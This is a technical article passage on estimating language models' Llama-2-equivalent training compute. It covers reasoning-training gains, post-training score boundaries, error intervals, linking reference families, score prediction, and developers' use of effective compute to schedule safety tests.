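Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning training. It uses an S-shaped curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models as the reference and compares the reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, equivalent compute rose by a factor of about 9. Across the GPT and Claude models and three science and mathematics tests, estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

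Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute of these models. But the gain comes from longer answers as well as better training. Epoch AI tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, and found that training and thinking time contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed about threefold.

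Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

Epoch AI thinks the gain from reasoning is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer architecture, at least on these tests. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers was worth 352× by 2023, but both estimates are very uncertain. The figure for reasoning could be too low because later GPT models also had better pretraining recipes, which makes the fitted curve too steep. Ho and colleagues' single line through all families is too steep for the same reason.

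The gain also varies a lot between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did little better than others on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photo was taken. Still, only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training works best on tasks with easily verified answers, which benchmarks tend to have, so the benefit for everyday work may be smaller.

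For most developers, there wasn't enough data to make an estimate. Another difficulty is that DeepSeek partly distilled V3, the base model of R1, from an earlier version of R1, so V3 isn't a clean example of a model without reasoning training.

Controlled training avoids uncertain pairs like these. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained on reasoning examples with models trained on ordinary instruction examples, at equal size, equal training compute and equal compute per answer. On mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters beat an instruction-tuned one with 14 billion, so its effective size was more than 4.7 times its actual size. At 3 billion parameters and above, models trained on 300,000 mathematical examples did better on mathematics than models trained on 1.3 million general examples, but worse on general tasks.

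### The best scores at a given pretraining compute

Another approach is to build post-training into the reference curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high post-trained models can score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They use about 5,000 existing evaluations and about 2,000 new ones. For each of six tests, they fit an upper boundary:

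q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, and σ is again the logistic curve. The boundary rises from y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fit the boundary so that 98% of models at each level of compute score below it. They do this by penalising a model above the boundary about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below.

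The comparison doesn't use the single best score because one unusual model could determine the result. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH collection, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. An isolated result like this may come from leaked questions or overfitting to the test.

| Test | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Movement over time |
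|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Large | Some, early on |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Large | Clear rise |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Small | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Small | Little |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Small | Little |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Small | Little |

The boundary moved on the two tests where post-training helps most. This makes sense because better post-training raises scores without adding pretraining compute. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, base models were already close to the boundary.

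To check stability, Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period and tested it in the next. On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a fairly weak check, because a deviation of 2 points can mean that twice as many models as intended are above the boundary, and the share doesn't show how far above it they are. The later periods were also only three months long.

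The new evaluations are better evidence because they include models released up to March 2026. The old boundary still lay above the best scores on most tests. The exceptions were mainly on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute. The newer curve for that test is therefore steeper, and no constant factor converts old compute equivalents into new ones.

In another fit, which uses model size and release date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 53.9% in the table, which pools all the periods, is probably far too low for recent models.

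The boundary can serve as a reference curve. A model's equivalent compute is then the pretraining compute at which the best post-trained models of a given period reach the same score. The curve needs a date, and its unit no longer comes from one family with one recipe. Updating it takes fairly little work, because a well-chosen set of models gives nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

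The comparison also needs a test on which more pretraining still improves scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that frontier models' scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but not on MATH Level 5 or Mock AIME. On an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU.

### Choosing what to hold equal

To study pretraining recipes, it is best to compare base models with base models, as Ruan and colleagues mostly did. But this leaves out most of what users get from a model, and it is impossible for closed models whose developers release only the post-trained version. It can also miss differences that appear only after post-training. On MuSR, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger base models, but larger post-trained models did better than smaller ones. On several tests, base models with more compute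 often scored lower than those with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute.

To compare finished models, evaluators can test the reference family and the other model under one protocol, with the same prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts. This prevents errors like the 70-fold increase for Llama-2 70B. But a shared token limit favors some models over others. A model without reasoning training may not benefit from a high limit, and Llama-2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, fewer than many reasoning models write for one hard problem.

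The protocol also has to specify how to choose among several attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap reasoning models extra attempts on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, and used Claude Opus 5.5, answering directly, as the reference. For programming, they then applied different selection rules to the same stored attempts. Using each problem's public examples to help choose raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500 and reduced the cost. Keeping an available attempt when the judging step failed recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost. Because the models and attempts were the same, any difference in equivalent compute would come entirely from the selection rule.

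When a model can use different amounts of compute to answer, the most complete result is a curve of its equivalent compute against its inference budget. The evaluator tests the model at several budgets and finds the equivalent compute for each, while keeping the reference family on one fixed protocol. The table shows this for the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which was trained with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. The scores are invented.

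| Tokens per answer | Compute per answer (FLOP) | Capability score | Llama-2 equivalent (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 0.10 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 0.45 | 4.2 × 10²³ | 4.0 |
| 16,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.75 | 6.7 × 10²³ | 6.4 |
| 64,000 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.80 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.9 |

The second column uses the rule of 2N operations per token, which leaves out the extra compute needed to attend to a long text. The column matters when models differ in size, because larger models use more compute per token. At the largest budget, about 120 million answers would take as much compute as training the model did. The compute used to answer therefore matters to a company with millions of users, though someone who needs a few hundred answers can ignore it.

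*GIM* (2026) treats each combination of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker and places them all on one scale. Raising GPT-5.4 Pro from the high to the extra-high level added only 0.012 log-odds, well within the margin of error. Across models, going from medium to high added an average of 0.26 on logical reasoning but only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial tasks. A single budget curve for general ability would hide this difference, so mathematics and factual knowledge need separate curves.

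Llama-2's base models are a poor reference for today's reasoning models under any protocol. If the Llama-2 models answer directly, the reasoning models' gains from reasoning training and longer answers show up as extra pretraining compute. If the Llama-2 models use chain of thought, they still lack the training that makes long reasoning useful. The equivalent compute can also be so far above Llama-2 70B's that nobody could carry out the training run. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025.

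A better reference would be a recent family with several sizes, the same reasoning training at each size, and published compute for pretraining and post-training. The evaluator could then test it with thinking off and at several thinking budgets, and match each reasoning model to the curve for the same budget. Until such a family is available, comparing reasoning models with one another at stated budgets is safer than converting their scores into Llama-2 compute.

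## Models outside the reference family's range, and the error in the result

Llama-2's three sizes span a factor of ten in training compute, and today's leading models are far above that range. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 600 times Llama-2 70B. On the reference curve's logarithmic axis, the Llama-2 models span 1 unit, and Grok 4's compute is 2.8 units above the largest. Its Llama-2-equivalent compute is probably even higher, since newer training methods tend to get more ability from each operation.

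### Equivalents without multipliers

For many closed models, including GPT-4, we can calculate an equivalent but not a multiplier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) that the exact training compute of frontier models is often proprietary.

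Anthropic has disclosed only a general limit on training compute. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). An upper limit on compute gives a lower limit on the multiplier. If a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had an equivalent compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, its multiplier would be more than 10.

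But we can't tell from "most" which models are below the limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that the figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Fable could still have used more than 10²⁶. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the first training run of the Opus 4 models, and now thinks that several of them took less than 10²⁶.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a likely range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so a multiplier based on it would be uncertain by a factor of four even without other errors. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra comes partly from the model's benchmark results, so dividing the model's equivalent compute by it is partly circular and will tend to make the model's efficiency look ordinary.

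### Why the error grows with distance

In the earlier worked example with invented scores, the Llama-2 curve has a slope of 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute, and the 70B model scores 0.90 at 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A model scoring 2.4 is 1.5 higher, so its equivalent compute is ten times as much, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the slope above the 70B model is 1.2 instead, the equivalent compute is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 80% more. For a model scoring 5.4, the same change in slope raises the equivalent compute from 8.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than fivefold.

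The error grows because the slope divides the whole distance from the reference models:

log C̄ = log C₀ + (P − P₀) / w

Here C₀ and P₀ are the compute and score of a point we know well on the curve. Between the smallest and largest reference models, points on both sides constrain the line. Outside that range, including below Llama-2 7B, nothing corrects a wrong slope.

Meta's training recipe also stops making sense far above the family's range. Meta trained every size of Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens, so a model with 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have 700 billion parameters and about 3 tokens for each. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have 42 trillion parameters, about 20 for every token. Nobody would train such a model. Under the usual scaling laws, its loss would stop falling much once the fixed amount of text became the main limit, so the real curve would flatten and some scores might be out of reach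 at any size. An equivalent that far above the range is therefore an extrapolation of the straight line and no longer estimates the compute Meta's recipe would need.

### Saturated tests

Strong models also tend to score near the top of older tests, where small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in capability. An increase from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, while an increase from 95% to 97% adds 0.53. Llama-2's log-odds on GSM8K with chain of thought rise by about 2.04 per tenfold increase in compute, so the first gain corresponds to 9% more compute and the second to 82% more.

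A few faulty questions can therefore change a model's equivalent compute a lot. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of a test's questions, so correct answers to them are marked wrong. The table shows how much this lowers the equivalent compute, again with a slope of 2.04. The last column gives the 90% margin from chance alone for a 200-question test.

| True accuracy | Equivalent too low by | Margin from 200 questions |
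|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 1.3× either way |
| 80% | 15% | 1.4× either way |
| 90% | 26% | 1.6× either way |
| 95% | 42% | 1.8× either way |

At a true accuracy of 99%, the estimated equivalent compute would be a fifth of the correct value. Using the same faulty test for the Llama-2 models hardly reduces this error, because they score in the middle of the range, where the faults have little effect.

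Adding a ceiling below 100% to the S-shaped curve would correct for this if we knew where the ceiling was, which an audit of the questions can establish. Estimating the ceiling from the scores works less well, because a strong model just below a ceiling of 97% scores much like a weaker model with no ceiling.

The S-shaped curve gives extra weight to score differences near the top, which is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, so that a two-point difference counts the same anywhere between those limits. The line fitted just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. If a model's compute equivalent changes a lot between the two curves, the test is too easy for that model.

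Combining tests of different difficulty is a better remedy. Ruan and colleagues found that their general capability score distinguishes models over at least five orders of magnitude of compute. A strong model can score well above Llama-2 70B, but the reference curve still ends at Llama-2 70B because the Llama-2 family has no stronger model.

Pretraining loss has no ceiling of this kind, and in late 2026 OpenAI published its own loss figures and proposed loss as a common measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that loss leaves out post-training. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports this objection. According to his figures, as reported by IT之家, the two models have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

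### Where the error comes from

Five sources of error affect a model's equivalent compute. A sixth, error in the model's own training compute, affects only the multiplier. The table applies them to two models on the invented Llama-2 curve. The margins in the second column are also invented. The last two columns are in units of log₁₀ C, where 0.30 means a factor of two in either direction.

| Source | Assumed 90% margin | Model scoring 0.45 | Model scoring 2.4 |
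|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 0.06 in score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Test protocol | 0.09 in score | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Choice of benchmarks | 0.15 in score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reference family's compute | 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Slope | 20% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| **Equivalent** | | **0.14 (1.4×)** | **0.34 (2.2×)** |
| Model's own compute | factor of 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Multiplier** | | **0.33 (2.1×)** | **0.45 (2.8×)** |

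We divide an error in score by the slope, 1.5, to convert it to an error in log compute. Error in the slope contributes its percentage error times the model's distance from the reference models' average log compute. That distance is 0.28 units for the first model and 1.58 for the second. Each total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is valid only if the errors are independent and fairly small.

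The choice of benchmarks adds more error than evaluators usually allow for. Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time, and the yearly rise in frontier capability ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. In LLaMA 2 units, equivalent compute would grow between 9-fold and 25-fold a year. That range leaves out uncertainty in the slope relating capability to compute, which was the main reason their estimates of yearly efficiency gains ran from 1× to 50×.

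They also found that capabilities came out 0.12 higher on benchmarks that developers report than on benchmarks that developers don't. The difference was not statistically significant, but it corresponds to 1.8 times the compute in LLaMA 2 units, so a bias too small to detect can still matter.

Some of this error is systematic. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most generations of Claude models, so adding another coding benchmark would raise the equivalents of nearly all of them together. The evaluation protocol can have a similar effect. When a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favours the models tested most often.

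### Resampling

Resampling carries these errors through without assuming that they are small. The evaluator repeats the whole calculation, perhaps 1,000 times, with slightly different data each time:

1. Draw questions at random from each test, with replacement, until the new test is as long as the old one. Use the same draw for every model, since a lucky set of questions helps the reference family too.
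2. Draw benchmarks in the same way, and recompute the capability scores.
3. Draw reference models, and refit the curve.
4. Draw the model's own training compute from its estimated range, if the aim is a multiplier.
5. Calculate the equivalent and the multiplier.

The interval is the middle 90% of the results. Many developers publish only an average score for each benchmark. In that case, the evaluator can't carry out the first step for questions, but can instead add random error of the right size to each score.

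The third step fails for Llama-2, which has only three models. When we draw three models with replacement, one sample in nine contains the same model three times, which gives no line. Two samples in three contain only two different models, and a line fits any two points exactly. For a small family, we need to use a formula instead.

Published intervals for capability scores can replace the first two steps. Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6 on its index, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. If we align the index with the scale of Ho and colleagues by matching the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a tenfold increase in LLaMA 2 compute corresponds to roughly 11 points. The top of o1-mini's interval then corresponds to about three times as much compute as the bottom, even if we know the slope exactly.

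### An interval for a value read back from a line

Reading compute from a score uses a fitted line backwards, and the usual margin of error for a regression doesn't apply. Edgar Fieller, a British statistician who had worked on insulin assays, gave the standard solution in *Some Problems in Interval Estimation* (1954). For a reference curve, it keeps every value of d that satisfies:

(Δ − w·d)² ≤ t²s² (1/n + d²/S)

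Here d is the distance of a possible equivalent from the reference models' average log compute, and Δ is the model's score minus their average score. The curve has slope w and is fitted to n reference models, whose scores typically differ from it by s. S is the sum of the reference models' squared distances from their average log compute, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The left side is the squared gap between the model's score and the curve at that compute. The right side is the largest squared gap consistent with the uncertainty in the curve, and it grows with d. If the model's own score has as much random error as a reference model's, 1/n becomes 1 + 1/n.

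Solving for the two ends gives:

d = [Δ/w ± (ts/w) √((1 − g)/n + (Δ/w)²/S)] / (1 − g), where g = t²s² / (w²S)

In the worked example, the 13B model lies almost exactly on the line, which would make the interval far too narrow. If the model scored −0.10 instead of −0.20, the slope would be 1.47 and R² would still be 0.995.

| Score | Equivalent (FLOP) | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
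| 0.45 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ to 8.5 × 10²³ | 3 |
| 0.90 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 1.65 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| 2.40 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 66 |

The intervals extend further up than down, because making the slope shallower raises the equivalent more than making it steeper by the same amount lowers it. They are wide mainly because t is 6.3 for three models, compared with 2.0 for seven. With Qwen1.5 as the reference and the MMLU scores in Ruan and colleagues' table, Mistral-7B has an equivalent of 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, with a 90% interval of only 1.7 to 2.4 × 10²³.

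The interval becomes unbounded when g reaches 1, meaning that the data can't rule out a slope of zero at the chosen confidence level. If the slope were zero, no amount of compute would raise the score. With three reference models, the interval is bounded at 90% confidence only if R² is above 0.976, and at 95% only if it is above 0.994. With five models, the thresholds fall to 0.65 and 0.77. The R² above 0.9 that Ruan and colleagues found within families does not guarantee a bounded interval for a family of three. On Meta's own MMLU scores for Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B, the interval is barely bounded at 90% and unbounded at 95%. An unbounded result is best reported by saying that the data give no upper limit.

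Fieller's interval accounts for random scatter around a straight line, but not for a bend in that line beyond the largest reference model. If a shortage of training text for Meta's recipe causes such a bend, even the widest interval in the table is too narrow.

### Linking one reference family to the next

The obvious remedy is to use a newer reference family with larger models. To keep reporting results in Llama-2 FLOP, we need to convert the new family's compute to Llama-2 compute. Suppose the new family needs 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP to match Llama-2 70B's invented score of 0.90. At that score, one FLOP in the new family is equivalent to four in Llama-2. If the new family's slope is 1.2 per tenfold increase in compute, it reaches a score of 2.4 at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying by four gives a linked equivalent of 1.5 × 10²⁵ Llama-2 FLOP.

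That is the same figure we got by extending the Llama-2 line with a slope of 1.2. Linking replaces the unknown part of the Llama-2 curve with the new family's curve. This is a great improvement because the new part is based on real models, but it provides no evidence about how Meta's old recipe would have performed, so the linked unit is a convention.

If the two families' slopes differ, the exchange rate also depends on where we link their curves. The natural place is the top of the old range, because that is where we start using the new curve.

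The tests have to change as well, since questions that separate newer models are too hard for Llama-2. Exam boards have the same problem when they compare candidates from different years, because higher scores can mean better candidates or an easier exam. In common-item linking, both exams include some of the same questions. The candidates' results on those questions show how the two groups differ, and the rest of the difference in scores must come from the exams. For language models, an older benchmark that is still run on new models can serve as the common items. Results from models tested on both the old and the new benchmarks can also provide the link.

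Common questions can link tests only if their difficulty stays the same. Psychometricians call a change in a question's difficulty item parameter drift. A school question can drift because teachers start to cover it, and a benchmark question because it leaks or because developers train for that format. The new models then look too strong on the common questions, so the linking procedure overestimates the difficulty of the new tests and every score on them comes out too high. The usual check is to compare the common questions with one another. If most become easier by a similar amount but a few become much easier, those few should no longer serve as links. This check misses drift that affects all the common questions by a similar amount.

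The link should also be the same for every group of test-takers. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, treat this as one of five requirements for equating, the strict kind of linking after which two tests are interchangeable. The tests must also measure the same thing and be equally reliable, the conversion must work the same in both directions, and it must not matter to a candidate which test they take. To measure how far a conversion depends on the group, they use:

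RMSD(x) = √(Σ wⱼ [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]²) / σ

In this formula, eⱼ(x) is the score on the second test that corresponds to x when only group j is used, e(x) is the corresponding score when the whole population is used, wⱼ is group j's share of the population, and σ is the spread of scores on the second test. A value near zero means the groups give nearly the same corresponding scores.

The link between two tests can differ greatly between kinds of language model. In Ruan and colleagues' table, CodeLlama 7B and Google's Gemma 7B both score 33.5% on HumanEval, but CodeLlama scores 31% on MMLU and Gemma 66%. A link calculated from code models would be useless for general ones. A sensible check is to calculate the link separately for each developer, and for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and convert the differences into compute.

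Errors accumulate along a chain of links. If each link has an independent random error of 20% in compute, four links give a typical error of about 45%. If all four links are 20% too high for the same reason, such as leaked questions, the errors multiply and the result is about twice what it should be. It is therefore better to use fewer links with more models in each. When Ho and colleagues included models with fewer benchmark results, most estimates hardly changed, but more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates. They fit all models and benchmarks at once, which avoids choosing a single path through the links, but a drifting benchmark can still distort the scores of models that were never tested on it.

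### What to publish with an equivalent

An evaluator who publishes an equivalent should give:

- the reference family, with the compute and score of each of its models
- the tests and the way of combining them, including the date or edition of the scale
- the test protocol for the reference family and for the other model, including any reasoning budget and tools
- the fitted slope, with its interval
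- the equivalent, with its interval, the confidence level and the sources of error that the interval covers
- the distance from the nearest reference model, if the equivalent lies outside the family's range, and a plain lower limit such as "above 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP"
- every link to another reference family, with the models or tests behind it and its estimated error
- the multiplier as a separate figure, if there is one, with the source and quality of the training-compute estimate.

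## What the equivalents have been used for: predicting scores and setting safety thresholds

Ruan and colleagues built their scale mainly to predict how well models would do on tasks outside the standard benchmarks. Separately, AI developers have used a similar quantity, effective compute, to decide when a model has improved enough to need new safety tests.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

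To test their predictions, Ruan and colleagues divided their 77 base models by training compute. They fitted the whole procedure, including the weights of the principal components, on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, and held back the other 30 for testing.

Each prediction starts from the held-out model's own benchmark results, so unlike an ordinary scaling law, the method can't forecast the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet. Ruan and colleagues clarified this two months after first releasing the paper. Their method can save an evaluator from running an expensive test on a model that already has ordinary benchmark results.

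The main test used four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Earlier researchers had called all four "emergent", meaning that models seem to do no better than guessing until a certain scale, then improve suddenly. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of Llama-2 7B's, because too many models below the original limit already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate the score, since its school mathematics problems may include this kind of arithmetic.

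The table compares Ruan and colleagues' method with a baseline that predicts accuracy from training compute alone. The typical errors are the square roots of their published mean squared errors, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from their fitted curves.

| Task | Typical error, compute alone | Typical error, capability score | Llama-2 equivalent at 50% accuracy (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
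| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ |

The capability score roughly halved the error on the first three tasks and cut it by more than two thirds on multiplication. The baseline was weak, though, because it fits a single curve to the actual training compute of every family and so can't allow for some training recipes being better than others. The comparison is good evidence that raw compute is a poor common scale, but it doesn't show that this capability score is the best replacement.

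The fitted curves also suggest why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Accuracy on three-digit subtraction rises from 10% to 90% over about a sixfold range of Llama-2 compute. If the models in a family are ten times apart in compute, one could score below 10% and the next above 90%. For the Persian questions, the same rise takes a nearly 80-fold range. Ruan and colleagues could see intermediate scores that might not appear within a single family because they had dozens of models from many families.

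The advantage over the baseline didn't depend much on where Ruan and colleagues divided the models. They varied the held-out share from 60% to 5%, and tried dividing the models by accuracy instead of compute. The capability score had much lower overall error than the baseline in seven of the eight set-ups for these tasks. Its predictions were less accurate for transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet, where they got the general rise right but not its exact course. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks don't cover the skills this task needs. On BIG-Bench Hard, training compute alone also gave reasonable predictions, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removed much of the noise, but it missed the unusual results of the Phi models.

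A curve fitted to 12 well-chosen models predicted the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K nearly as accurately as one fitted to all 47. Ruan and colleagues searched for the combination of whole families that minimised the expected prediction error, which favours models with varied strengths. They always included Llama-2, and their 12-model set consisted of the Llama-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon families. Randomly chosen sets predicted much less accurately, even with 20 models.

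### Agent tasks and predictions registered in advance

In the second test, Ruan and colleagues used overall scores from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The models were instruction-tuned, and many had no published training compute, so the researchers could not divide the models by compute or use it as a baseline. They instead held out the top 10% of performers on each benchmark, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

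Based on the errors Ruan and colleagues report, their predictions were typically off by about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. Both errors are small, given that the held-out models scored more than 10% above those used for fitting. But the data include only 27 instruction-tuned models, so each test covered three at most, and one or two unusual models could have changed the AgentBench result. When Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

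Held-out data don't fully protect against overfitting, because researchers can still make choices after seeing the results. Ruan and colleagues used three principal components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. To guard against this, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama-3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B.

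They judged the predictions accurate on the four BIG-Bench tasks. On GSM8K, they found the predictions for direct answers "a bit off", though still better than those based on training compute.

The Persian result is much better evidence for the formulas than the subtraction result because that check was much harder to pass. On subtraction, the fitted curve already gives a model like Llama-2 13B about 96%, so almost any strong model released in 2024 should score close to 100%. On the Persian questions, the curve gives Llama-2 70B only 16%, so the newer models fell on the part where accuracy was still rising steeply.

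Ruan and colleagues also tested their method on three harder benchmarks: GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. It again beat the compute baseline, but they fitted new formulas for these benchmarks, so the results don't test the registered ones. In the Oxford thesis, principal components also predicted high scores on BIG-Bench Hard better than parameter count did, which supports the general approach.

### Why the reference family drops out of the predictions

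Ruan and colleagues drew their prediction curves against Llama-2-equivalent compute, so it would be natural to take accurate predictions as support for using Llama-2 as the reference. But for any one task, the equivalent is only the capability score in different units. The predicted accuracy Y of model m depends on its capability score P:

Y = σ(P)

Here σ is again the logistic curve, without the small adjustment for guessing that some tasks need. The reference curve gives P = w_f log C̄ + b_f, so we can also write:

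Y = σ(w_f log C̄ + b_f)

We calculated C̄ by subtracting b_f from the score and dividing by w_f. The second equation multiplies by w_f and adds b_f back, which returns the original score. Any reference family with a slope above zero gives exactly the same prediction.

For example, a model with a score of 0 on word unscrambling has a Llama-2 equivalent of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a predicted accuracy of 50%. If the reference family were one that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach that score, the model's equivalent would be almost three times as large, but its predicted accuracy would still be 50%. This is easy to see in Ruan and colleagues' list of registered formulas, which gives each prediction in terms of Llama-2-equivalent compute, principal components and benchmark results.

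Even a badly wrong reference curve would leave the predictions unchanged, because any error in converting a score to compute cancels when we convert it back. On AgentBench, for example, the fitted curve reaches 50% at about 3 × 10²⁶ Llama-2-Chat FLOP, roughly 400 times the compute of Llama-2 70B. Nobody knows whether Meta's recipe would reach that score with that much compute, but the prediction is the same either way.

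Accurate predictions therefore support the capability score and its weights, but they don't test the choice of reference family. Testing the reference curve requires predicting a reference model's score from its compute. Llama-2 34B allows a small test of this kind because it is not in Ruan and colleagues' data. A line through Meta's MMLU results for the other three sizes predicts 62.3% for the 34B model, and Meta reports 62.6%. On that line, the reported score corresponds to an equivalent compute only 3% above what Meta used. This is a very good result, but it covers only one model on one benchmark, and the model is in the middle of the family's range.

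### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Several AI developers have policies for testing whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Thorough tests take time, so developers need a rule for when to repeat them. A rule based only on training compute would miss improvements in training methods. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) used "scaling" to mean increasing a model's capabilities through either more training compute or better algorithms. Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic improvements in one number.

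The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. In effect, this is reference-equivalent compute with the developer's own earlier recipe as the reference.

Suppose a developer has tested one model and then trains another with three times the compute. If the new training recipe needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, matching the new model with the old recipe would take six times the first model's compute, so effective compute has risen sixfold.

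Google aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The second rule was useful because fine-tuning can improve a model a lot with very little compute. Google estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the Chinchilla study's advice to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, since each would then grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

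Anthropic's threshold was lower. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the October 2024 version, describes a routine preliminary check that would lead to a new comprehensive assessment if effective compute had risen more than fourfold since the last one, or if six months had passed. One participant objected that the word "routinely" didn't guarantee a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

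Both policies used effective compute only to decide when to test a model, and used the test results to decide which safeguards it needed. Mismeasuring effective compute would therefore cause a test to happen too early or too late.

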